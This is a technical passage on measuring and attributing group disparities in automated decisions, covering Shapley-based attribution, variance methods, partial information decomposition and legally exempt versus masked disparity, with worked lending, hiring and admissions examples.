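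Begley and colleagues also tested whether a developer could hide unfairness from the scores. They trained a neural network on the Adult data, then retrained it with a penalty for responding to sex. The two networks made the same prediction for more than 98% of people, and the demographic parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The score for sex dropped to zero, but the scores for marital status and relationship rose, so the total still showed the disparity. The test supports reporting the total alongside the individual scores. It also shows that a developer can easily move credit from the protected attribute to its proxies while changing very few decisions.

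A total disparity of zero can also hide offsetting errors. Lundberg's SHAP article simulates 10,000 loan applicants whose true risk of default does not depend on sex. In one scenario, the records understate women's job history, which makes women look riskier, and omit some of their defaults, which makes them look safer. The model learns the second error through a score for purchases from "brand X", which is correlated with sex. The two errors roughly cancel, so men and women get similar average scores. Each feature's share of the disparity shows both effects, and women who don't shop at brand X get worse credit scores than they should. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) also addresses the problem that demographic parity can hold while a model treats groups differently, and proposes to test for equal treatment by how people's features interact with the model.

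The simulation also shows that the shares give little information about the cause of a difference. The share for reported income is large when the records understate women's incomes, but it would be just as large if women really earned less, which would call for a different remedy. Lundberg can separate errors in the features from errors in the recorded defaults by adding sex to the model as an input. The disparity that came from missing defaults then moves from the brand X score to sex, while the share for job history does not change. This works in a simulation where the outcome is independent of sex, but with real data the share for sex could also reflect real differences in risk.

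### What to put in place of an absent feature

The procedure draws values for absent features from the whole population, but an auditor could choose them differently. Suppose an absent test in the two-test example always counts as a pass. The gap is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30 with only the first test real and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 with only the second, and the Shapley shares become 0.19 and 0.09. If an absent test always counts as a fail, nobody is approved unless both tests are real, and each test gets a share of 0.14.

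| Replacement for an absent test | First test's share | Second test's share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a random applicant | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Always a pass | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Always a fail | 0.14 | 0.14 |

All three splits add up to 0.28 and describe the same model, but each compares the applicants' real results with a different alternative, so each suits a different question. Drawing from the population is a sensible default for a question about group disparity, and Datta and colleagues defend it by arguing that the question suggests no particular baseline. But an employer thinking of dropping the second test might prefer "always a pass", since the model would then treat every applicant as having passed it. Readers of an audit therefore need to know which alternative it used, as well as the shares.

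When features are correlated, drawing the absent ones at random can create applicants who could not exist, such as a "husband" who has never married. Begley and colleagues call it more natural to draw the absent features from people who resemble the applicant on the others, but they use the simpler random draws.

### Dividing mutual information, and negative contributions

Dutta and colleagues define an interventional contribution measured in bits. Let Ŷ(X_S) be the model's decision when it receives the real values of the features in S and, for every other feature, a constant such as its average. The value function is v(S) = I(Z;Ŷ(X_S)), and a feature's contribution is its Shapley value for this v.

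In the two-test example, the total disparity is 0.064 bits. If "pass" replaces the result of an absent test, the first test contributes 0.054 bits and the second 0.010. The first test then accounts for 84% of the disparity in bits, compared with 68% in percentage points. If the results of absent tests are drawn from random applicants instead, the split between the tests is about 54% to 46% in both units.

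A feature can receive credit without carrying any information about the group. Suppose one course score equals Z + U, where Z is the group and U is an applicant's ability, independent of the group, and a second score equals U. A model that subtracts the second score from the first recovers Z. The disparity is 1 bit, and Dutta and colleagues' measure assigns ¾ of it to the first score and ¼ to the second. This split seems right, because the first score alone would produce only half a bit.

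Negative contributions have different causes in the two units. In percentage points, a feature has a negative contribution if it mostly favours the group that is worse off overall, as longer job tenure did in the linear example. Since mutual information is never negative, a contribution in bits can be negative only if the feature offsets disparity that other features would otherwise produce.

Dutta and colleagues illustrate this with a college that admits high-scoring applicants from one group and low-scoring applicants from the other. Half of each group scores high, so both groups have a 50% admission rate and I(Z;Ŷ) is zero. If the auditor holds the score constant, the decision depends only on the group, and the disparity is 1 bit. If the auditor holds the group constant, the disparity is zero. The Shapley value gives the group +½ bit and the score −½ bit. The score's contribution is negative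 because using the score equalizes the admission rates. This doesn't mean that the score protects anyone, since the college still rejects every high-scoring member of the second group.

### The two-stage group-Shapley method

The methods above give each feature a share but no margin of error. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues add one with a procedure that first treats the groups as players and then analyzes the features.

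Let m be a rate such as the true positive rate, with m_M for men, m_W for women and m for everyone, and let β be the rate that a random classifier would achieve. In the first stage, the value of a set of groups is the rate among those people divided by β, and the empty set has value zero. With two players, the Shapley formula gives

φ_M = (m + m_M − m_W) / 2β

φ_W = (m + m_W − m_M) / 2β

The two values differ by (m_M − m_W)/β, so with two groups the first stage only divides the gap by the baseline. The values are equal exactly when the rates are equal. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues prove such equivalences for demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency, which requires decisions to be equally reliable across groups.

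The second stage recalculates φ_M and φ_W for every subset of the features and uses the Shapley value to divide each among the features. Feature k contributes Cᵏ_M to the men's value and Cᵏ_W to the women's, so its share of the gap is Cᵏ_M − Cᵏ_W. Because the Shapley value is additive, dividing the gap directly would give the same share.

The separate figures for men and women are easy to misread because the women's value φ_W includes the men's rate with a minus sign. A feature can therefore have a negative contribution for women just because it raises the men's rate, without lowering the women's rate.

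The more useful addition is the significance test. For the gap as a whole, it is the ordinary test for comparing two proportions. For feature k, the statistic is

z = (Cᵏ_M − Cᵏ_W) / √[ Var(Cᵏ_M) + Var(Cᵏ_W) − 2 Cov(Cᵏ_M, Cᵏ_W) ]

In large samples, z follows a standard normal distribution if the feature contributes nothing to the gap. The test treats the trained model as fixed, so its intervals account for chance in who was sampled for the evaluation data, but not for how retraining the model might change the shares.

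Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied the method to the Adult data, also known as Census Income. Their classifier averaged five models and used only age, years of education, weekly hours and marital status. They measured equal opportunity, which requires the classifier to identify high-earning men and high-earning women at the same rate. The gap between the two rates was 0.482 times the baseline (95% interval 0.407 to 0.557), or about 24 percentage points, since the baseline was 0.5.

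They divided the gap by Shapley and by four other rules that keep efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Three of the five rules show the range of answers:

| Feature | Shapley | Equal Surplus | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.430 | 0.817 | 0.131 |
| Weekly hours | 0.281 | 0.218 | 0.087 |
| Education | 0.067 (n.s.) | −0.152 (n.s.) | 0.042 |
| Marital status | −0.296 | −0.402 | −0.019 (n.s.) |
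| Total | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Shares marked "n.s." do not differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The Solidarity column adds up to half of the gap because the Solidarity rule halves the difference between two groups in the first stage.

The Equal Surplus rule is the cheap one. It gives each feature the gap that the feature produces alone, and divides what is left over equally:

share of i = v({i}) + [ v(all) − Σ v({j}) ] / n

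This rule needs n + 1 values of v instead of 2ⁿ, but it violates the null-player condition. In the two-test example with "pass" as the replacement, a third input that the model ignores would get a share of −0.07. Interventional attribution is attractive largely because it gives ignored inputs nothing, so this is a serious loss. On the census data, the rule nearly doubled the share for age.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues count a feature as a source of unfairness if its share is significant under at least three of the five rules. Age, weekly hours and marital status meet this criterion, and education does not. The vote is weaker evidence than it would be if the rules were independent. Of the two remaining rules, the Consensus value is the average of Shapley and Equal Surplus, and the Least Square Prenucleolus gives nearly the same shares as Shapley here.

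Marital status has a puzzling negative share, which means that it narrows the gap, to women's advantage. On the same dataset, Datta and colleagues found that marital status widened the gap more than any other feature, and Begley and colleagues found that it contributed heavily to unfairness. Those two studies measured demographic parity, not equal opportunity, and gave their models many more features. They also resampled absent features, whereas Amri-Jouidel and colleagues drop them. If dropping a feature means refitting the classifier without it, the shares describe several models, not just the one in use. Any of these differences could have reversed the sign, so an auditor should hesitate to call marital status good or bad for women based on one decomposition.

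As a check, the team applied a standard correction for equalized odds and repeated the analysis. The gap fell to 0.047, and neither the gap nor any feature's share of it was still significant. The overall true positive rate also fell, from about 81% to 68%.

### Methods based on variance

Global sensitivity analysis, which engineers use to find out which inputs matter in a computer simulation, takes a different route. Its basic measure is the Sobol' index, the share of the variance in a model's output that one input explains:

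Sobᵢ = Var(E[f(X) | Xᵢ]) / Var(f(X))

Bénesse and colleagues apply such indices to the protected attribute. In the two-test example, group membership explains 0.14² / (0.34 × 0.66), or about 9%, of the variance in approvals. They use four versions of the index, which differ in whether they count influence through correlated inputs and influence an input has only in combination with others. Comparing versions can reveal a proxy. If a model uses postcode but not race, and the two are correlated, the ordinary index for race is positive, but the version that removes the effect of correlation is zero. Bénesse and colleagues also prove that all four can be estimated with confidence intervals in large samples.

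A related measure, the Cramér–von Mises index, uses every possible cutoff on the score, not just the variance. It can therefore detect differences in spread that comparisons of averages miss. However, none of these indices divides a gap among features. The index for income measures how much income influences decisions in general, which may have little to do with the difference between groups.

Fairness influence functions, which Ghosh, Basu and Meel proposed in 2022, use variance to divide the demographic parity gap among features. If a group's approval rate is p, the variance of its yes-or-no decisions is p(1 − p), so dividing the variance by 1 − p gives p. The method splits each group's variance into a part for each feature and each combination of features, scales the parts by 1/(1 − p), and subtracts one group's parts from the other's. The differences add up to the gap. The method reports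 the joint effect of several features separately, whereas a Shapley division shares it among those features.

In the two-test example, it credits the first test with 0.06, the second with 0.22 and their combination with about −0.001. Resampling credited the first test with 0.15 and the second with 0.13. The second test gets so much credit here because it explains most of the variation in decisions within group A, which is not the same as explaining why group A does better than group B.

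Suppose instead that both groups pass the second test at a rate of 0.5, while the first test's rates stay at 0.8 and 0.5. The gap is now 15 points, and only the first test can be responsible. Resampling attributes all 15 points to the first test. The variance method attributes about 18 points to the second test and about −2 each to the first test and the combination, so an auditor who relied on it would investigate the wrong test.

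### Computing cost

An exact Shapley division requires computing v for every subset of features, and each value of v is an average over every pairing of a person with a possible replacement. For 30,000 people, that is 900 million runs of the model per subset. In practice, auditors draw a random sample of feature orders and estimate each gap from a sample of pairings.

The number of pairings does not depend on the size of the dataset. Datta and colleagues calculate that 37,000 samples are enough to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with 95% probability. On an ordinary computer in 2016, computing one-at-a-time influence on group disparity took 0.6 seconds for logistic regression and almost four minutes for a kernel support vector machine, which is slow to run. The Shapley version for individual decisions took 7 seconds for logistic regression and 42 minutes for the support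 vector machine.

Calculating a margin of error for the shares takes more computation. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues used the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on resampled data. With only four features, 1,000 repetitions took between 78 and 99 minutes for each rule on 56 processor cores. Their formula for the variance covered all five rules in 8 minutes. The two methods mostly agreed. For the Least Square Prenucleolus, though, only the bootstrap interval for education (0.020 to 0.133) excluded zero; the formula gave −0.025 to 0.178.

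Sampling does not help an auditor who has only records of past decisions. It is also incomplete where staff can override the model, as they can at most large mortgage lenders, because rerunning the model reproduces only part of the lender's decision process.

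## Crediting a feature with the group information it shares with the decision

Distributional attribution needs only records of each applicant's features, group and final decision, so it suits outsiders who cannot run the model and institutions where a person makes the final decision. Dutta and colleagues describe college admissions as combining a model's output with the judgement of a reviewer, who considers factors that the recorded features don't capture and almost always knows the applicant's group.

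The method measures how much of the group information in the decision is also in a given feature. It cannot show that changing the feature would change the disparity, so Dutta and colleagues call a feature's share its "potential" contribution.

A measure of the group information a feature shares with the decision has to consider group, feature and decision together, because correlations between pairs of them are not enough. For example, an essay score might reflect both an applicant's first language and their reasoning. If a college admits people on reasoning alone, and both language groups reason equally well, the essay score correlates with both the group and the decision even though there is no disparity in admissions to explain.

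### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer proposed as a general framework in 2010, splits the information that two sources carry about a target. Here the target is the group Z, and the sources are the decision Ŷ and a feature X, or a set of features. There are four parts, none of them negative:

- Uni(Z:Ŷ|X) is the unique information in the decision: what it reveals about the group that the feature does not.
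- Uni(Z:X|Ŷ) is the unique information in the feature.
- Red(Z:(Ŷ,X)) is the redundant information, which is in both.
- Syn(Z:(Ŷ,X)) is the synergistic information, which appears only to someone who sees both.

Dutta and Hamman (2023), in *A Review of Partial Information Decomposition in Algorithmic Fairness and Explainability*, illustrate redundant and synergistic information with American zip codes. A person's zip code and county give redundant information about race. Each digit of the zip code may reveal nothing about race on its own, but the digits together reveal a lot, so their information is synergistic.

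They also give an example of each kind of disparity from federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Suppose two banks are the same size, half of all customers are women, and the "feature" is which bank a customer uses. If both banks have the same mix of customers and approve all men and no women, the decision has one bit of unique information about sex. If one bank serves only men and approves them all, while the other serves only women and rejects them all, that bit is redundant, because the bank reveals a customer's sex just as well as the decision does. If both banks have the same mix, but one approves all men and no women while the other does the reverse, the bit is synergistic. Men and women then have equal approval rates overall, and working out a customer's sex requires knowing both the bank and the decision. *Demystifying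 Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) uses this split to explain why a model can be fair overall and unfair at each bank, or the reverse.

Three identities link the four parts to ordinary mutual information:

I(Z;(Ŷ,X)) = Uni(Z:Ŷ|X) + Uni(Z:X|Ŷ) + Red(Z:(Ŷ,X)) + Syn(Z:(Ŷ,X))

I(Z;Ŷ) = Uni(Z:Ŷ|X) + Red(Z:(Ŷ,X))

I(Z;X) = Uni(Z:X|Ŷ) + Red(Z:(Ŷ,X))

Subtracting the third from the first gives a useful fourth:

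I(Z;Ŷ|X) = Uni(Z:Ŷ|X) + Syn(Z:(Ŷ,X))

The second identity matters most for attribution. It divides the disparity I(Z;Ŷ) into a part the feature shares and a part it does not.

The standard teaching example has three bits. Suppose Z consists of a person's sex, ethnic group and disability status, which are independent and each have two equally common values, so Z has an entropy of three bits. One file lists each person's sex, ethnic group and a scrambled entry for disability status, which is correct if a coin landed heads and reversed if it landed tails. A second file lists the person's ethnic group and the result of the coin toss. Sex is one bit of unique information in the first file, and the second file has no unique information. Ethnic group is one bit of redundant information because it is in both files. Disability status is one bit of synergistic information because recovering it requires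 both files.

Mutual information alone cannot determine this split. The first file has two bits about Z, the second has one, and together they have three. Those totals would be the same if the first file listed sex and ethnic group and the second listed disability status, but then no information would be redundant or synergistic. The identities are three equations in four unknowns, so they determine only the difference between redundant and synergistic information, which is zero in both cases. Separating the two requires a definition of one of the four parts, after which the equations give the other three.

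### Defining unique information

In *Quantifying unique information* (2013), Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues define the unique part by what a person could do with it. Suppose one person sees the decision on an applicant and another sees the applicant's feature, and each chooses an action, such as a bet, whose reward depends on the applicant's group. The decision has unique information if, for at least one set of actions and rewards, the person who sees the decision does better on average. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes the same idea as a requirement that someone who claims to have unique information be able to prove she has something the other person lacks.

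The definition follows from this idea in a few steps. How well someone can bet on the group using the decision depends only on how Z and Ŷ are jointly distributed. How well someone can bet using the feature depends only on Z and X. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore require the amount of unique information to depend only on these two pairwise distributions. Let Δ be the set of all joint distributions Q of (Z, Ŷ, X) that have the same pairwise distributions as the real data. Unique information must be the same for every Q in Δ. The conditional mutual information I(Z;Ŷ|X) is the sum of unique and synergistic information, so as Q varies, only the synergistic part changes. The definition takes the lowest value:

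Uni(Z:Ŷ|X) = min over Q in Δ of I_Q(Z;Ŷ|X)

This assumes that at least one Q in Δ has no synergistic information. Bertschinger and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that synergy depends on how all three variables behave together, so nobody should be able to detect it from the pairs alone. Without the assumption, but with the requirement about pairs, the minimum is an upper bound on the unique information, and the corresponding redundant information is a lower bound on the true redundancy. For an auditor, the definition therefore gives the recorded features as little credit as any measure that meets the requirement could.

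There is also a simple test for whether the unique information is zero. By a theorem that David Blackwell proved in the 1950s, nobody can profit from seeing the decision instead of the feature exactly when a fixed rule, possibly a random one, can turn the feature into an imitation of the decision with the same relationship to the group. In symbols, there must be probabilities λ(x;y) such that

P(Z = z, Ŷ = y) = Σ P(Z = z, X = x) λ(x;y), summing over x

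The lender in the first section approved 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners in both groups. Anyone who knows an applicant's income can imitate the lender's decisions by approving at those two rates, which reproduces the group rates of 60% and 40%. The decision therefore has no unique information about the group. Income has 0.125 bits of information about the group, of which 0.029 are redundant with the decision and make up the lender's whole disparity.

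In less convenient cases, a computer has to find the minimum. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) gives an algorithm for finding it. That paper also notes that researchers had not agreed on how to measure the parts. But *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) adopts this definition, together with the three-bit example.

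### The potential contribution

With redundant information defined, Dutta and colleagues use it as the value function for a Shapley division. For a subset S of the features, with X_S their values,

v(S) = Red(Z:(Ŷ,X_S)) = I(Z;Ŷ) − Uni(Z:Ŷ|X_S)

This is the group information that the decision shares with those features, and it is zero when S is empty. The potential contribution of feature i, written PotentContri(Xᵢ), is its Shapley value for this v, which is the average change in redundant information from adding feature i to a set of other features.

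The employer in the previous section approves applicants who pass both tests, and the total disparity is 0.064 bits. The second test carries 0.029 bits about the group, all redundant with the decision, because the decision alone is enough to reproduce the test's pass rates in the two groups. Counting a random 97% of approved applicants and 26% of rejected ones as having passed gives the real rates of 60% and 40%. The first test carries 0.073 bits about the group, of which 0.047 are redundant.

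| Tests in S | Redundant information with the decision (bits) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| First only | 0.047 |
| Second only | 0.029 |
| Both | 0.064 |

The first test adds 0.047 bits if it comes first and 0.035 if it comes second, so its potential contribution is the average, 0.041 bits. The second test adds 0.029 bits if it comes first and 0.018 if it comes second, so its potential contribution is 0.023 bits. The first test's share of the disparity is therefore 64%. Interventional attribution in bits gave it 84% when a pass replaced an absent result, and about 54% when a random applicant's result replaced it.

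**Potential contributions are never negative.** The proof needs one fact, which Bertschinger and colleagues established: adding a feature to X_S cannot increase the unique information in the decision. Let Q be the distribution that attains the minimum for X_S. Extend it to a distribution Q′ that includes the new feature Xᵢ, by drawing Xᵢ from its real distribution given Z and X_S, without regard to Ŷ. Q′ has the correct pairwise distributions, so it is one of the candidates in the new minimisation. It also satisfies

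I_Q′(Z;Ŷ|X_S,Xᵢ) ≤ I_Q′((Z,Xᵢ);Ŷ|X_S) = I_Q(Z;Ŷ|X_S) + I_Q′(Xᵢ;Ŷ|Z,X_S)

The last term is zero because of how Q′ draws Xᵢ. So Q′ gives a value no higher than the old minimum, and the new minimum cannot be higher either. Unique and redundant information add up to I(Z;Ŷ), which stays fixed when a feature is added, so the redundant information cannot fall. The Shapley value is an average of these changes in redundant information, so it cannot be negative.

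**The contributions add up to the disparity minus the unique information in the decision.** By the efficiency property of the Shapley value, they sum to v of the full set, so

Σ PotentContri(Xᵢ) = Red(Z:(Ŷ,X)) = I(Z;Ŷ) − Uni(Z:Ŷ|X)

The contributions therefore sum to at most I(Z;Ŷ), with equality exactly when Uni(Z:Ŷ|X) = 0. Since none of them is negative, each also lies between zero and I(Z;Ŷ).

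The first theorem in Dutta and colleagues' paper leaves out the summation sign, although the proof uses it. As printed, the theorem means that a single feature's contribution equals the whole disparity exactly when the decision has no unique information. The two-test case is a counterexample, because the two tests together explain the disparity completely but neither accounts for all of it alone.

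Contributions are never negative because mutual information measures the strength of a dependence, not its direction. Job tenure, which narrowed the gap in the second section's linear score, would still get a positive potential contribution. With two groups, every feature whose distribution differs between them gets a positive contribution whenever the decisions differ too, even if the decision-maker never looked at the feature. This follows from a result of Bertschinger and colleagues that identifies when redundant information is zero. A positive contribution therefore does not show that a feature widened the gap or that anyone used it.

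### The unexplained remainder

The unique information in the decision, Uni(Z:Ŷ|X), is the part of the disparity that the potential contributions do not account for. It is zero when the recorded features fully determine the decision. It is also zero when the reviewer is erratic but the errors are independent of the group given the features, so random inconsistency does not count as unexplained disparity. This is because I(Z;Ŷ|X) is zero in both cases, and the unique information is one of its two non-negative parts.

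At the other extreme, suppose a reviewer ignores the application and approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The groups are equally large, and the recorded features, taken together, are independent of the group. Redundant information cannot exceed I(Z;X), which is zero here, so every feature gets a potential contribution of zero and the whole disparity of one bit is unexplained. For a milder reviewer who approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the disparity is 0.029 bits, and all of it is likewise unexplained.

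This is something that interventional attribution cannot do, since it examines only the model. But the size of the remainder depends on what the records contain as well as on what the reviewer does. If the same reviewer approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, different records give different results:

| Recorded features | Sum of potential contributions (bits) | Unexplained (bits) |
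|---|---|---|
| Independent of the group | 0 | 1 |
| Income, distributed as in the lender example | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| A postcode that identifies the group exactly | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the postcode gets credit for a disparity that comes entirely from a reviewer who never looked at it. The remainder cannot exceed H(Z|X), the uncertainty about the group that remains once the features are known. A detailed file with many proxies for the group will therefore leave little of the disparity unexplained, however the reviewer behaves.

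The remainder can also be zero when applicants with the same features get different treatment and the features are poor proxies. The second lender approved 80% of group A's high earners, only 50% of group B's, and 30% of low earners in both groups. Its overall approval rates were 60% for A and 34% for B. A lender that approved 86% of high earners and 21% of low earners, whatever their group, would have the same overall rates. By Blackwell's condition, the decision therefore has no unique information, and income gets credit for the entire disparity of about 0.05 bits. The unequal treatment of high earners appears only as 0.023 bits of synergistic information, which the potential contribution excludes. An auditor would notice it by also calculating I(Z;Ŷ|X), or by comparing approval rates within each income band.

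A remainder of zero is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer ignored the group. A positive remainder, apart from sampling error, shows that the recorded features cannot account for all of the disparity. But the reviewer may have relied on something unrecorded that differs between the groups, such as an interview. Economists face the same ambiguity with the unexplained part of a wage gap.

There is a quick way to check for a positive remainder without solving the minimisation problem. Because the redundant information is at most I(Z;X),

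Uni(Z:Ŷ|X) ≥ I(Z;Ŷ) − I(Z;X)

If the decisions reveal more about the group than all the features do together, the features leave at least that excess unexplained. This check works best with a few well-chosen features, because a long list will usually predict the group better than any yes-or-no decision could.

### The simulated admissions study

Dutta and colleagues demonstrated the potential contribution on simulated college applications. Half of the applicants have Z = 1 for gender and half have Z = 0. Let U be an applicant's ability, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of gender. There are three recorded features:

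- GPA, the grade point average, is above the college's threshold (1) for one applicant in ten and below it (0) for the rest, regardless of gender.
- The score on the GRE, a standard entrance test for graduate school, is Z + U, so it favours applicants with Z = 1.
- The reference score is U.

The committee's decision is a rating from 0 to 5:

Ŷ = Z + GPA + 2U + N

N stands for a manual evaluation, which adds a point for one applicant in ten at random. An outside observer sees only the features, genders and ratings, not this formula. The researchers drew 10,000 applicants and used dit, a software package for discrete information theory, to estimate the redundant information for each set of features.

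They found that the GRE and reference scores together had more redundant information with the rating than either had alone, so the references received a potential contribution even though they are independent of gender. As with the two course scores in the previous section, subtracting one score from the other reveals gender exactly.

The simulation is simple enough to calculate the exact values that the estimates should approach. The rating carries 0.477 bits of information about gender. The GRE score alone shares 0.397 bits of this, and adding the references raises the shared amount to the full 0.477. GPA shares none on its own and adds none when combined with the other features.

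| Feature | Redundant information alone (bits) | Potential contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| GRE score | 0.397 | 0.437 |
| References | 0 | 0.040 |
| GPA | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of contributions | | 0.477 |

The results are sensible, and giving the references 8% of the credit seems fair for a feature that matters only in combination. But the study did not test the measure on the problem that motivated it. The manual evaluation was random, so it introduced no disparity to detect. Even if a committee had openly favoured one gender, the remainder would have been zero and the measure would have missed the disparity, because the GRE and reference scores together identify each applicant's gender.

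The calculation requires solving a separate minimisation for each subset of the features. Dutta and colleagues suggest a shortcut called early truncation. Redundant information never falls as features are added to a set, and it cannot exceed I(Z;Ŷ). So once the redundant information for a set S is within a small margin ε of I(Z;Ŷ), adding features can raise it by at most ε, and one can skip every larger set that contains S. In the admissions example, the GRE and reference scores together already reach this limit, so there is no need to evaluate the full set.

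As described, the shortcut works only if there is almost no unexplained disparity. If the unexplained disparity is larger than ε, no set of features comes within ε of I(Z;Ŷ), and the calculation must go through every subset. An easy fix is to compute Red(Z:(Ŷ,X)) for the full set first and use it as the limit in place of I(Z;Ŷ), because the value for every set containing S lies between the value for S and the value for the full set. Even then, the shortcut avoids much computation only if a few features account for nearly all of the redundant information.

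### Later work on real data

Nobody appears to have published a study that divides a real lender's or college's decisions into potential contributions, but later studies have used the same tools on real data to answer related questions.

The closest work is *Information-theoretic quantification of inherent discrimination bias in training data for supervised learning* (2025), a workshop paper that combines PID with the Shapley value and tests the results on many real and synthetic datasets. It scores features by how much they could contribute to discrimination in any model later trained on the data, not by their share of a disparity in existing decisions. This approach continues earlier work on feature selection, including *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021). The 2025 paper also derives several measures of discrimination and shows that those suited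 to demographic parity can conflict with those suited to equalized odds.

Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, computed the four parts on the Adult census data, but with the true outcome Y in place of a feature. Their question was how much of the information about sex in a model's income predictions is also in people's actual incomes. They trained neural networks with penalties for violating different fairness criteria. These included predictive parity, which requires men and women with the same prediction to have the same chance of a high income. Three of their seven models show the range of results, in bits:

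| Penalty for violating | In both prediction and outcome | Only in the prediction | Only in the outcome | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| Predictive parity | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Both, and equalized odds | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.000 |

The disparity in the predictions is the sum of the first two columns. For the model with the predictive parity penalty, it is 0.033 bits, about four fifths of which are redundant with actual incomes. The first and third columns always add up to about 0.037 bits, the information about sex in the actual incomes, which no model can change. The predictions in the last row contain no information about sex, but the row is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy, because a model that made the same prediction for everyone would produce exactly the same figures.

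Features such as images need an extra step, because the minimisation works on variables with a limited number of values. In *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024) use a neural network to sort image data into clusters, then compute the decomposition on the clusters. They tested this on Waterbirds, an image set in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The background's unique information about the type of bird was much larger than any information in the bird itself. The background's unique information fell sharply after they reweighted the data to weaken the link between bird and background. The study does not concern groups of people, but it shows that one can estimate unique information for inputs far more complex than an admissions file, at least after heavy compression.

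In *DispaRisk*, Vasquez, Domeniconi and Rangwala (2025) measure the information that a particular family of models can use, rather than using PID. They train a model from the family to predict the outcome and compare the uncertainty left in its predictions for each group. They then mask one feature at a time to see how the uncertainty changes. Their data covered 299,285 people in a US census survey, 24,802 tweets and 50,000 images of people. The method can handle text and images directly, but an auditor has to know or guess what kind of model the decision-maker uses, which outsiders often cannot find out.

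## Setting apart the disparity that job-related features account for

The potential contribution credits every feature that shares group information with the decision, whether or not the employer had a good reason to use it. An employer who tests software engineers on coding may accept that the test widens a gap between groups and still argue that nobody should do the job without passing it. On this view, the useful measure is the disparity that the features required for the job don't account for.

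The idea comes from law. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets an employer defend a practice that produces a disparity if the employer shows that the business needs the practice. The Equal Pay Act permits pay differences between men and women that merit or seniority can explain. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) start from these two statutes in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*. They also cite *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the Title VII defence failed because the Supreme Court held that certain aptitude tests were not related to the job. In the paper, a feature is critical if the job requires it. The disparity that critical features account for is exempt, and the rest is non-exempt.

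### Explainable discrimination

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), had already divided a gap in this way, into "explainable" and "bad" discrimination. Their example is an imaginary university with two programmes:

| Programme | Women: applicants | Women: admitted | Men: applicants | Men: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 15% | 200 | 25% |
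| Computer science | 200 | 35% | 800 | 45% |
| Both | 1,000 | 19% | 1,000 | 41% |

The gap is 22 points. Women mostly apply to medicine, which is harder to get into, and each programme also favours men by 10 points. Žliobaitė and colleagues separate the two effects with the same calculation as Kitagawa's two-component method. They replace each programme's two rates with their average, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates the university would admit 36% of men and 24% of women. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points, and the other 10 are bad discrimination. In symbols, with e for the programme and P*(e) for its averaged admission rate,

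explainable part = Σ [ P(e | men) − P(e | women) ] × P*(e), summing over the programmes

What is new is the judgement attached to each component: one is acceptable and the other is not.

The result depends on the choice of P*. Keeping the number of admissions in each programme fixed instead gives rates of 17% and 43%, so programme choice would explain 15.6 points and leave only 6.4 unexplained. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject those rates because they make a programme look more selective just because many of its applicants are women, whom it discriminates against. The rates would then attribute part of the discrimination to the programme itself. This is a good reason to reject them, although Žliobaitė and colleagues accept that fixing the number of places may suit some settings, such as scholarships.

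Sometimes the explanatory features account for the whole disparity. In 1973, Berkeley's graduate departments admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but a comparison within departments showed a small bias in favour of women. Forcing the overall rates to be equal in such a case would discriminate against men, which is the main argument for excusing any part of a disparity. *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, 2013) is a later paper on the subject by the same three researchers.

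### Total, visible and masked disparity

The university calculation compares group rates. Dutta and colleagues ask what would have happened to the same person in the other group, which requires a structural causal model: a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its causes and of some unobserved factors. Let U stand for all the unobserved factors that are independent of the group, such as innate ability or luck. Every feature is then a function of Z and U, and so is the decision:

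Ŷ = h(Z, U)

If changing Z while holding U fixed never changes Ŷ, the model is counterfactually fair. Dutta and colleagues measure departures from this by the total disparity,

I(Z;(Ŷ,U)) = I(Z;Ŷ|U) = H(Ŷ|U)

The first equality holds because U is independent of Z, and the second because Z and U together determine Ŷ. The last expression is zero exactly when both groups get the same decision for each value of U.

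With two groups of equal size, the total disparity in bits is the share of people whose decision would change if they belonged to the other group. Knowing U leaves two equally likely decisions for those people, which is one bit of uncertainty, and no uncertainty for everyone else. The measure does not depend on the size of the change, so it suits final decisions better than raw scores. A score that adds a thousandth of a point for one group has a total disparity of one bit, the same as a score that adds fifty points.

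The total has two parts:

- Visible disparity is I(Z;Ŷ), the dependence that shows in the decisions themselves.
- Masked disparity is the remainder, I(Z;(Ŷ,U)) − I(Z;Ŷ), which equals I(Z;U|Ŷ) and so is never negative.

In the standard example of masking, an employer shows a job advertisement to members of group A whose coding skills are above a threshold and to members of group B whose skills are below it. Half of each group is above the threshold, so the visible disparity is zero, as with the college that admitted one group's high scorers and the other's low scorers. But each person would get the opposite treatment if they had the same skills but belonged to the other group, so the total disparity is one bit, all of it masked. The skilled members of group B never see the advertisement, even though it is relevant to them.

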